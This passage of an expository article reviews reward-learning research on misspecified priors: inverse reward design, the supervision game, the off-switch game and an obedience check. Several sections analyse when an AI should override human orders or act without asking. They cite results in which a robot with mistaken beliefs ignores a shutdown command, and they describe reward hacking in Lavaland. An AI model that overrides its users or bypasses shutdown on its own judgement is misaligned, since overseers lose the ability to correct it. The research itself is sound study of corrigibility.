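# Detecting Misspecified Priors in Reward Learning from Stated Specifications

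## What it means for a reward learner to have the wrong prior

Reward learning is a family of machine learning methods for inferring what people want from what they say and do. It arose because objectives are hard to write by hand. A designer usually has a few situations in mind when writing an objective for a robot or program, and an objective that works well in those can produce bad behaviour in others. A reward learner therefore treats its stated specification (the written objective, order or rule that people give it) as one piece of evidence about what they want. Its inferred objective may differ from the stated one.

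Sometimes the difference between the inferred objective and the specification is the whole benefit of the method, because people misspeak and forget things. It can also come from a bad assumption built into the learner. When the two repeatedly disagree in the same direction, the people who run the system have to work out which explanation applies.

### Rewards, policies and Bayes' rule

A reward function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A policy is a rule that maps each situation, called a state, to an action or to a probability for each available action. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action, written Q*(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward after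 taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, liken it to the economic concept of revealed preference. Biologists have used IRL to study animals, and Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list uses in robotics, Google Maps navigation and driving in heavy traffic. Most of those applications produce a single best-fitting reward function. Bayesian IRL, the version that Bajgar and colleagues develop, assigns a probability to every candidate reward function. They connect it with three principles that Stuart Russell proposed for beneficial AI: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what these are, and human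 behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The probabilities change by Bayes' rule. For a candidate reward function R and some data D,

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

Here P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before the data arrive. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person who wanted R would have produced exactly these data. P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability of R given the data. The denominator P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the candidates, which makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. The hypothesis space is the set of candidates with a prior above zero. A candidate outside it has a prior of zero, and because the rule multiplies by the prior, its posterior is also zero whatever the data.

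### A model of how people choose

The likelihood needs an account of how wishes turn into behaviour, which is the learner's human model. The usual choice is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, person, who takes better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β × Q*(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each action is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all available actions. When the rationality coefficient β is 0, the person acts at random, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best action. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time when β = 1 and about 95% of the time when β = 3.

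*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for the Boltzmann formula. For a person who does not optimise, but whose choices are on average within a fixed margin of the best, the formula gives the distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. The formula remains standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes language models on people's comparisons between outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that standard RLHF methods hold β fixed as a measure of the overall noise in the feedback.

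Jeon and colleagues also extended the formula from actions to statements, which matters for any learner that takes instructions. The formula requires the set of options from which the person chose and a "grounding" that links each option to something the robot could do. For example, someone who switches a robot off chooses to stop it where it stands rather than let it carry on, so the learner can infer that the person preferred the stop. Similarly, someone who gives an instruction chooses among the things they might have said. A robot that stays perfectly still has literally obeyed "Do not go into the water", but the formula accounts for the fact that someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. A written reward function is also a choice among the reward functions its designer might have written, and inverse reward design starts from this idea.

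### A delivery assistant

Suppose a shop owner tells an automated delivery assistant each morning to keep costs low. The assistant considers two hypotheses: the owner wants low cost (C), or the owner wants speed but says "cost" anyway, perhaps out of habit (F). Before the first message, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.3 to C and 0.7 to F. Under its human model, an owner who wants low cost says "cost" with probability 0.9, and an owner who wants speed says it with probability 0.8.

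| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of saying "cost" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: wants low cost | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.325 |
| F: wants speed, says "cost" anyway | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.675 |

The two products add up to 0.83, and 0.27 / 0.83 is about 0.325. The message raises the probability of C, as it should, but only from 0.3 to 0.325.

Suppose the assistant must choose between a cheap van and a fast courier, and that the right choice is worth 1 to the owner and the wrong one 0. The courier has an expected value of 0.675 and the van 0.325, so the assistant books the courier, even though the owner asked it minutes earlier to keep costs low. The arithmetic is correct, but the instruction barely changes the assistant's belief because the human model makes it nearly as likely under F as under C. The likelihoods are 0.8 under F and 0.9 under C, a ratio of 1.125,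 and a ratio of 1 would have left the probabilities unchanged. Receiving the same message on ten mornings would move the belief further, though how far depends on whether each message counts as new evidence.

### Three errors

People use "the wrong prior" to describe three different errors in a reward learner, and the same update can contain any of them.

The true objective may be missing from the hypothesis space. Suppose the owner really cares that goods arrive unbroken, and says "cost" because breakages run up her bills. Neither C nor F describes her, but the posterior still divides all its probability between them. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a household robot whose possible objectives include nothing about distance from the table. A person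 pushes the robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no hypothesis that represents this preference. Bobu and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods that track uncertainty do not help by themselves, because that uncertainty is about which hypothesis is correct, not whether any of them is. A larger hypothesis space does not necessarily solve the problem either. The more flexible the space, the more easily some wrong hypothesis fits the person's input fairly well, and the remaining mismatch is then mistaken for ordinary human noise.

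A second possibility is that the true objective is in the hypothesis space but has too little prior probability. If nine in ten owners who use the service want low cost, the prior for C should have been 0.9, and the same message would have raised it to 0.91. Any prior above about 0.47 would have led the learner to send the van. This error is milder in principle, because data can outweigh a poor prior. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) relies on a standard theorem that, in the paper's setting, the learner's average estimate converges on the truth as orders accumulate if the prior gives the truth a probability above zero. The theorem assumes a sound model of the human, and it doesn't limit how many mistakes the learner makes before converging.

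Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, show how a wrong prior can arise and slow learning. In their example, a user teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee is careful about the laptop on the table but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. A standard method infers a belief about the user's wishes from these demonstrations and uses it as the prior for a round of questions. The belief is reliable about the laptop but misleading about the person, so the robot has to use its early questions to correct what it wrongly learned. Merker and colleagues instead keep the belief where the teaching was careful, flatten it where the user was inattentive, and push the weight on irrelevant objects towards zero. In simulation this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The standard method's prior was wrong because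 it assumed the user was attending to everything, so a mistaken model of human behaviour at one stage can become a mistaken prior at the next.

The third error is in the human model. In the delivery example, the suspicious number is 0.8, the probability that an owner who wants speed says "cost". Suppose we treat the owner's word as a choice of the delivery it names, with the same payoffs of 1 and 0. With a β of about 2.2, an owner who wants low cost then says "cost" with probability 0.9, and an owner who wants speed says it with probability 0.1. No β can produce 0.8, because noise alone never leads a person to pick the worse of two options more than half the time. The 0.8 is therefore a separate assumption about how shop owners talk. If the true figure is 0.1, the first message should have raised C to 0.79, and any figure below about 0.39 would have raised it enough to send the van.

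Real people depart from the noisily rational model in many ways. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they like walking. They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After she had waited six days, a learner that assumed noisy optimality was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she did it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility that Alice overweights the present, never became confident that she did not care. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) identifies a different kind of gap, which is that the Boltzmann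 formula describes people who pursue a reward imperfectly but does not by itself cover people who are still learning what they want.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much harm a wrong human model does. In simulations of short-sighted and otherwise irrational people, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a learner inferred rewards far less accurately when it always assumed a Boltzmann-rational human than when it knew about the person's irrationality. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved that, for continuous actions, it is always possible to construct a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. But the construction changes behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe, which real biases are unlikely to do. The paper also proved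 that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the human model, so a better model tightens the guarantee. Roughly, the condition is that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found many natural biases that satisfy this condition and a simple navigation problem that does not.

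Skalse and Abate (2023) report similarly mixed results in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. The Boltzmann model tolerates at least moderate error, but a model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates very little. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate, which is a problem because researchers often choose the rate more or less arbitrarily.

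For stated specifications, the relevant part of the human model is how people communicate, and making that part more sophisticated can make the robot's inferences worse. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a "literal" person, who pursues the objective, with a "pedagogic" one, who acts to teach it. If walking on the grass is allowed, the literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while the pedagogic person deliberately walks on the grass. A robot that expects teaching will therefore treat a literal person's walk on the pavement as stronger evidence than it is that the grass is off limits. Milli and Dragan tested both models on demonstrations from sixty people, and the literal model did at least as well even with those who were trying to teach. They warn against replacing the problem of specifying objectives with the equally hard problem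 of specifying humans.

### Why a departure is ambiguous

The assistant that booked a courier for the owner who asked for low cost may have everything right. If 70% of owners like her want speed, and 80% of those say "cost" anyway, then booking the courier is correct about two times in three, and obeying her words would be the worse policy. But she may instead want unbroken goods, the prior on low cost may have been too low, or the 80% may have been a bad guess. The courier's bill and the posterior of 0.325 on low cost are the same in all four cases, so neither can be used to tell them apart.

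Seeing what the owner really wants would separate them, but Steinhardt and Evans stress that human values are never directly observed. One can check a forecast of what a person will do next against what they actually do, but one cannot check an inferred objective this way, and several reward functions may explain the same behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations. Asking the owner again is of limited help, because the assistant will interpret her reply through the same human model. Jeon and colleagues caution that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

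Researchers have drawn three different conclusions. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, hold that a written reward function is only an observation about what its designer wants, and that the learner is meant to depart from it where it fits badly. Milli and colleagues accept that a learner should sometimes disobey, but if it disobeys where a sound model would predict obedience, they treat this as a detectable symptom of a wrong model and a reason to fall back on following orders. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a learner with a faulty prior or reward function cannot be relied on to find the fault itself, and that people need a shutdown command that works even when the learner's beliefs are wrong.

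## The case for treating a stated objective as evidence

A designer typically adjusts a reward function until the robot behaves well in her tests, so the finished function is evidence mainly about the situations she tested. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based inverse reward design (IRD) on this fact. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. There is no lava where she tests the robot, and she does not think of it when she writes the reward function, so a robot that maximises the function literally may later drive into some.

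### From a written reward to a posterior

IRD treats the function Alice wrote, called a proxy in the paper, as her attempt to get good behaviour from this robot in this training environment. Each reward function is a list of weights w on features such as terrain types. The reward for a trajectory ξ (a path through the environment) is the weighted sum w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts how much of each feature the trajectory contains. Here w* denotes the weights that capture what Alice wants, w̃ the weights she wrote, and M̃ the training environment.

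The central assumption is that Alice is likely to write a proxy to the extent that it produces training behaviour that her true reward would rate highly:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

The expectation E is an average over the trajectories that the robot would follow in M̃ under the proxy. The formula is the Boltzmann model applied to choosing a reward function instead of an action, so a higher β means a more reliable designer. Suppose the dirt path is worth 2 more to Alice than a shortcut over the grass. With β = 1, she is about 7.4 times as likely to write a given proxy that sends the robot along the dirt as a given one that sends it over the grass. She is equally likely to write any two proxies that both send it along the dirt, however different their numbers are.

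Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for any candidate w:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Here φ̃ is the average feature counts the robot would collect in training under the proxy Alice wrote. The divisor Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential term over every proxy she could have written. Without it, a candidate that gave high reward to everything would seem to explain any proxy extremely well. With it, a candidate gains only if the behaviour produced by Alice's proxy scores well compared with the behaviour her other options would have produced.

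Lava is an example of a gap in the specification. No training trajectory touches lava, so the lava count is zero under every proxy, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z̃(w). Candidates that differ only in giving lava 0 or −100 therefore have the same likelihood. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the posterior on that weight equals the prior. The number Alice's function gives for lava is no evidence about its true weight, although the same function is strong evidence about grass.

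### Computing it and acting on it

Z̃(w) takes a great deal of computation because it covers every possible proxy, and for each one the learner must solve a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave. It also changes with w, so it does not cancel when the learner compares candidate values of w. Statisticians call a posterior with this kind of term doubly intractable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The one they call Sample-Z draws a limited number of proxies at random, plans for each, and adds up only those, along with the behaviour that the candidate w would itself produce. The other, MaxEnt-Z, replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

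Z(w) = (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns IRD into maximum entropy IRL, a standard way of learning from demonstrations. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the proxy, then updates as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times, where a higher β represents more trust in the designer.

A robot that maximises expected reward acts as if the posterior's average reward were certain, so its uncertainty about lava has no effect. So that uncertainty affects its behaviour, the robot in the experiments samples a set of candidate weights and chooses the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward. In preliminary tests, taking the worst case separately at each step was much more robust than taking it once for the whole trajectory. With the per-step method, a single sampled candidate that penalises lava is enough to keep the robot off it, whereas the whole-trajectory method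 needs one candidate that assigns low reward to every terrain type at once.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because a reward of zero is meaningful only relative to a baseline. Using the average training features as the zero point worked best. It makes the robot fall back on the kind of behaviour that Alice had seen and approved.

### Lavaland

The experiments used Lavaland, a simulated grid where the robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. They compared IRD, under each approximation, with a robot that maximised the proxy literally.

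Two versions gave the robot clean indicators of terrain type and used randomly chosen proxies. In one, lava had its own indicator but never appeared in training. In the other, the robot had two sensors whose readings matched throughout training but differed on lava, which one classified as a target and the other as grass. That version models reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure that no longer tracks what the designer cared about. Any division of the weight between the two sensors gives the same training behaviour, so IRD does not favour the division in the proxy, and the cautious planner heads for a target that both sensors recognise. IRD avoided the lava reliably in both versions.

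The other two versions were harder because the robot had no terrain indicators, only 50-dimensional readings whose distribution depended on the terrain. The simulated designer assigned +1 to target cells, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, and did not account for lava. With a proxy from a linear regression on 1,000 sample readings, the results resembled those of the simple versions. With a proxy from a classifier that sorted each cell into one of the three known types, every method did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target, and IRD had to work from the classifier's output.

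These experiments support a fairly narrow claim, because no person wrote any of the proxies and the designer's mistakes were omissions. The robot's caution also didn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unforeseen pot of gold as well as unforeseen lava. They expected the posterior to be more useful for asking the designer follow-up questions.

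### What one written reward leaves open

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user, Alice, and her flight-booking assistant. Alice likes cheap flights but would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function penalises only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks the job is done. Because the assistant never wrongly chose an overnight flight in testing, she does not think to penalise one. Inverse reward design (IRD) can infer that the nonstop flight was the best of those available, but not how much more she would pay to avoid flying overnight. A human assistant with the same information could not work that out either.

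The remedy is to ask Alice to choose among small sets of reward functions, including some that lead to suboptimal behaviour. In the example, she compares two functions that both ignore stopovers. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which reveals what the original function left out. Smaller queries help because picking the best of five reward functions has only five possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 120 complete rankings. In simulations, as few as five randomly chosen small queries led to better behaviour in new environments than full IRD, and choosing the most informative query each time did better still.

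A learner can also get more evidence from additional specifications. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, and the learner multiplies their IRD likelihoods. This is valid only if the designer's errors in different environments are independent, given what she wants. If she habitually overlooks noise, she will repeat that error in each environment, and the learner will count it as several independent pieces of evidence.

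### Orders from a fallible person

Milli and colleagues studied a sequence of orders instead of a written reward function. In their supervision game, a person knows the weights θ of her reward function, but the robot does not. In each round she orders an action, and the robot carries it out or does something else. The rounds are independent, so the robot gains nothing by experimenting.

The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot does what the person ordered, and the autonomy advantage as the expected reward from the robot's action minus the expected reward from the ordered one. The advantage is zero whenever the robot obeys, so the robot can gain from its own judgement only by sometimes disobeying.

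Theorem 1 concerns a robot that maximizes expected reward given everything it has observed. Because reward is a weighted sum of features, an action's expected reward depends only on the posterior mean of θ, so the robot chooses the action that is optimal for that mean. The ordered action is always one of its options, so if its posterior is correct, the robot's choice does at least as well in expectation as the ordered action, and the autonomy advantage is never negative.

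The same reasoning applies to the delivery assistant, if its figures are right. On the first morning it books the courier whatever the owner says, which is right for 70% of owners. An obedient assistant is right only when the owner names what she wants. Owners who want low cost name it nine times in ten, and owners who want speed name it only two times in ten, so an obedient assistant is right with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The autonomy advantage is therefore 0.70 − 0.41 = 0.29.

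That guarantee holds on average over owners drawn from the prior, but individual owners can end up worse off. An obedient assistant would give owners who want low cost what they want nine times in ten, while this assistant never does so on the first morning.

Theorem 2 covers the case where the robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth as orders accumulate. The robot's autonomy advantage then converges to its largest possible value, the gap between the reward from perfect orders and the reward from the person's actual orders. Its obedience converges to the probability that her order is the best one, because a robot with the right θ always picks the best action and so follows her only when she has picked it too. The probability that the estimate is still wrong goes to zero, and since rewards are bounded, so does the expected reward lost to a wrong estimate.

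If a person choosing between options worth 1 and 0 orders the better one 90% of the time (a β of about 2.2), the advantage approaches 0.1 and obedience approaches 0.9. If she does so 70% of the time (a β of about 0.85), they approach 0.3 and 0.7. A robot therefore has more to gain from overriding a less reliable person, but it learns more slowly from her orders because they are noisier evidence. Milli and colleagues found both effects in simulations with ten actions, ten features and a standard β of 0.5. Obedience fell steadily as the robot learned, until the robot followed only optimal orders.

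By Theorem 3, the best robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she is perfectly rational, every θ that the robot still considers possible makes all her orders optimal, including the current one. The current order is therefore also optimal under the average over those possibilities, so the robot obeys. Conversely, if the robot always obeys, its advantage is zero in every round. By Theorem 2, the advantage approaches its largest possible value, so that value must also be zero, and her orders leave no room for improvement.

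Everyone sometimes gives imperfect orders, so a robot with a correct model gets worse results if it never disobeys. The loss is greater when the person giving the orders makes more mistakes.

### The off switch

Switching a robot off is also an order, and the same reasoning gives the robot an incentive to allow it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) considers a robot that can take an action but does not know U, the action's value to the person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

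If the robot waits for a rational person to decide, the person allows the action when its utility U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), while acting without the person is worth the larger of the average U and 0. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. This result resembles the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant might book an expensive hotel, worth anything from −40 to 60 to its user with equal probability. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because the user approves 60% of the time and the hotel is then worth 30 on average.

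The incentive to wait comes entirely from what the person's decision reveals. If a shutdown were like a lightning strike, unrelated to U, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn, and waits only if the person is perfectly rational. The paper's example is an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. For cases in between, the authors assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

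Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot waits when it is unsure and she discriminates well between good and bad actions. It goes ahead on its own judgement when it is confident and her decisions are erratic. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, criticise the assumptions about the robot's belief and the person's errors as unrealistic, and offer a fully game-theoretic analysis instead.

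Making the robot very uncertain so that it always waits can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait, but its usefulness fell, and fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has written code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

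| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide from her version alone. Her best choice is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it averages 2, for an overall average of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. This raises the overall average to 7/4, because legacy code can do little harm and is worth 3 to users of version 1.0, who would have refused it.

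Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is still optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the user does not. Outside that case, the effects of information are hard to predict. In a variant with three versions, telling the user her full version number instead of just the first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, and the assistant then asks about one type of code instead of both. Giving the assistant a limited way to send messages can also make it ask less often. These results assume that the user is rational and that both sides have correct beliefs. Bypassing the user is therefore not enough to show that the assistant's model is wrong, although Garber and colleagues warn that it may still be undesirable if the payoffs leave out part of what she cares about.

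### Expected behaviour instead of a true reward

The models so far assume that what people say reflects a single true reward function, but Mechergui and Sreedharan, in *Expectation Alignment*, doubt that one always exists. On their account, a person starts with expectations about behaviour, such as the robot reaching the door and never entering the puddle. She then picks a reward function that would produce that behaviour in the world as she imagines it. The function is misspecified if at least one of its optimal policies in the real environment violates one of her expectations.

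Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The person specifying the reward mistakes each switch for the other. Any reward function that looks right to her makes the robot press the unsafe switch, and any function that works looks wrong to her. They conclude that a method such as IRD, which looks for one reward function that fits both the intended and the actual environment, cannot succeed here. This conclusion depends on attaching the reward to the switch, since a reward attached to the safe end state would be right in both environments. The example therefore shows that people may write their mistaken beliefs about the means into a specification of the end.

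The method that follows from this account works backwards from the written reward. It finds the states that no optimal policy would visit in the world as the person pictures it, which are candidates for places she wants the robot to avoid. It also finds the states that every optimal policy would visit, which are candidates for her goals. It then looks for a policy in the real environment that avoids the first set of states and visits the second. If none exists, the robot asks her whether a particular state matters.

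On five kinds of grid world, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the task and grid size, and it never returns a policy that breaks an expectation. A modified version of IRD broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. That comparison is weak evidence about IRD's inference because the modified version did not compute a posterior. It assigned high and low rewards to the same two lists of states, and it could not ask questions.

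### A correct prior and human model

All of these arguments assume that the learner starts with sound beliefs about people, including a hypothesis space that contains the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that IRD cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward function or a reasonable approximation of it. If the Lavaland robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those three numbers would capture what Alice wants. In the supervision game, a robot will refuse even the first order if no θ in its hypothesis space makes that order the best action. Milli and colleagues warn that the autonomy advantage can then turn into what they call "rebellion regret". They also looked for signs of a wrong model in how often the robot disobeys early orders. Carey built counterexamples in which a robot with mistaken beliefs ignores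 a shutdown command.

The learner's model of the human also has to be right. "Inverse Reward Design" assumes that designers make independent, random errors and leaves systematic biases to future work. Mindermann and colleagues simulated Alice's answers with the same formula their learner used to interpret them, so the learner's model of her was correct by construction. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume the robot already knows how the person pictures the robot's world.

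Neth shows how sensitive the off-switch result is to this assumption. Suppose the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, so that booking outright is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5. If the user's answer misrepresents her wishes more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant will calculate that it does better to book without asking. That may be sensible if its confidence in the hotel is justified, but an assistant with a strange prior would reason the same way. Neth points out that writing down the correct prior is presumably just as hard as writing down the correct reward function, which uncertainty about objectives was supposed to make unnecessary.

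In the delivery example, changing the prior alone reverses the result. If nine in ten owners actually want low cost, an assistant that trusts its prior of 0.3 still books the courier for everyone on the first morning and is right for 10% of them. An assistant that followed their instructions would be right for 83%.

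## The case for treating repeated departure as a warning

Learners with sound beliefs and learners with badly wrong ones will both sometimes override their users, so overrides are a warning only if they happen more often than they would with a sound learner. Milli and colleagues found a type of learner that should almost never override its users early on if its model is right, so early overrides suggest that the model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues instead measure how well the best of the learner's hypotheses explains what a person did.

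### Why the first order should almost always succeed

The learner in Milli and colleagues' test has no prior. It computes the maximum-likelihood estimate of the person's reward weights θ, meaning the weights that make her orders so far most probable, and takes the best action for those weights. Without its prior, the delivery assistant would work the same way. It would send the van instead of the courier, because owners who want low cost are slightly more likely to say "cost".

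Theorem 4 in the paper generalises this. After one order, a maximum-likelihood learner obeys whenever some set of weights makes the ordered action the single best one. Multiplying those weights by a larger and larger number increases the ordered action's lead in proportion, so the probability the Boltzmann formula gives the order approaches 1. It never reaches 1, so the likelihood has no maximum unless the size of θ is capped. If the cap is generous, some permitted weights give the order a probability above one half, and the maximum-likelihood weights must give it at least as high a probability. The ordered action is then the most probable one, which under the Boltzmann formula makes it the best according to those weights, so the learner carries out the order.

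The exception is an order that no weights can make best, which is called a dominated order. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions and two features:

| Action | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (−1, −1) | −(θ₁ + θ₂) |
| a₂ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₃ | (1, 1) | θ₁ + θ₂ |

Action a₃ is best when θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, a₁ is best when it is negative, and all three actions tie when it is zero. No weights make a₂ the single best action, so a learner that picks the best action for its estimate will not follow an order to take a₂, whatever its estimate is.

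The theorem also shows that if any learner of this kind would follow a given first order, the maximum-likelihood learner would too. A Bayesian learner has no such guarantee, because a strong enough prior can outweigh a single order.

Theorem 5 also shows that the maximum-likelihood learner doesn't need to know β, how reliable the person is. The Boltzmann formula multiplies θ by β, so the orders carry information only about the product. A learner that assumes half the true β estimates weights twice as large, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. But a wrong β can mislead a Bayesian learner, because β determines how much an order counts against the prior.

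### Missing and surplus features

A person who gives a dominated order has either made a mistake or cares about something the learner's features leave out. The number of features affects how often such orders occur. In the example above, the features of a₂ are the average of those of the other two actions, so a₂ cannot score higher than both of them.

If a learner knows only one feature and has ten actions available, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best. When the person chooses for unrelated reasons, about eight in ten of her orders are for actions between those two, and the learner refuses them. With more features, more of the actions can be best. If ten actions have randomly drawn values on nine or more features, none of them is an average of the others, so any of them could be best and the learner follows every first order.

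Milli and colleagues simulated learners with too few and too many features. Learners with too few obeyed less than they would have with the true model, and their autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning that blind obedience would have served the person better. Learners with too many obeyed more, because they had more ways to make sense of the person's orders and so treated fewer of them as mistakes. Their autonomy advantage stayed positive and still converged to its maximum, because the true objective remained in the hypothesis space, with a weight of zero on each irrelevant feature. Milli and colleagues conclude that giving a robot too many features is far better than giving it too few.

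### The obedience check

The check begins with a burn-in period of B rounds in which the robot follows every order. The robot can do this without losing its long-run advantage. Milli and colleagues show that a robot that obeys blindly with some probability, and otherwise acts on its own estimate, can still reach the maximum advantage if that probability shrinks to zero. A burn-in is the special case where the probability is 1 for B rounds and 0 afterwards.

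For each burn-in order, the robot works out what it would have done if that had been the first order it ever received. It then computes the share of orders it would have followed:

Õ₁ = (1/B) × Σᵢ 1{argmaxₐ θ̂₁(hᵢ) · φᵢ(a) = oᵢ}

Here oᵢ is the order in round i, φᵢ(a) lists the features of action a in that round, and θ̂₁(hᵢ) is the estimate based on that order alone. The term in curly brackets is 1 if the robot's own choice matches the order and 0 otherwise. If dominated orders are rare under a sound model, Õ₁ should be close to 1. The designer picks a small tolerance ε. The robot keeps obeying permanently if Õ₁ is below 1 − ε and starts to act on its own estimates if Õ₁ is above it.

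In the simulation, the person had ten features and chose among ten actions, and the burn-in lasted ten orders. The robot with the check earned more than a maximum-likelihood robot without one when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

A test based on ten orders is coarse because Õ₁ can only move in steps of 0.1. With any ε below 0.1, one refusal keeps the robot obedient permanently. A robot whose model would lead it to refuse 10% of first orders still has about a 35% chance of passing.

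More seriously, a robot can be certain to pass the check even if it lacks the feature that matters most. With ten actions and nine random features, no order is dominated, so Õ₁ is 1 even if the person cares only about a tenth feature. Adding features makes a robot more obedient, and therefore safer, but it also weakens the check. Without its prior, the delivery assistant follows either "cost" or "speed" as a first message, so it too would pass even if the owner really wanted unbroken goods.

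The check can also wrongly flag a sound model. Theorem 5 covers a learner that misjudges how careless the person is, but the person's actual carelessness still affects the check. Where dominated actions exist, a careless person orders them more often than a careful one, which lowers Õ₁ even when no feature is missing.

Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what simple property could play the same role for the optimal, fully Bayesian robot. The delivery assistant, for example, always books the courier on the first morning, though its own model predicts that owners will say "cost" 83% of the time. It would therefore disobey 83% of first messages even if its model were correct. If nine in ten owners actually want low cost, it would disobey 89%. That difference is small, so counting refusals would take a long time to expose the wrong prior. Comparing the assistant with a version that has no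 prior would show that the prior caused the override, but not whether the prior was wrong. Milli and colleagues treat having a simple check as a reason to prefer the maximum-likelihood learner, although Carey doubts that a faulty learner can be trusted to find its own fault.

### Rationality as confidence in the model

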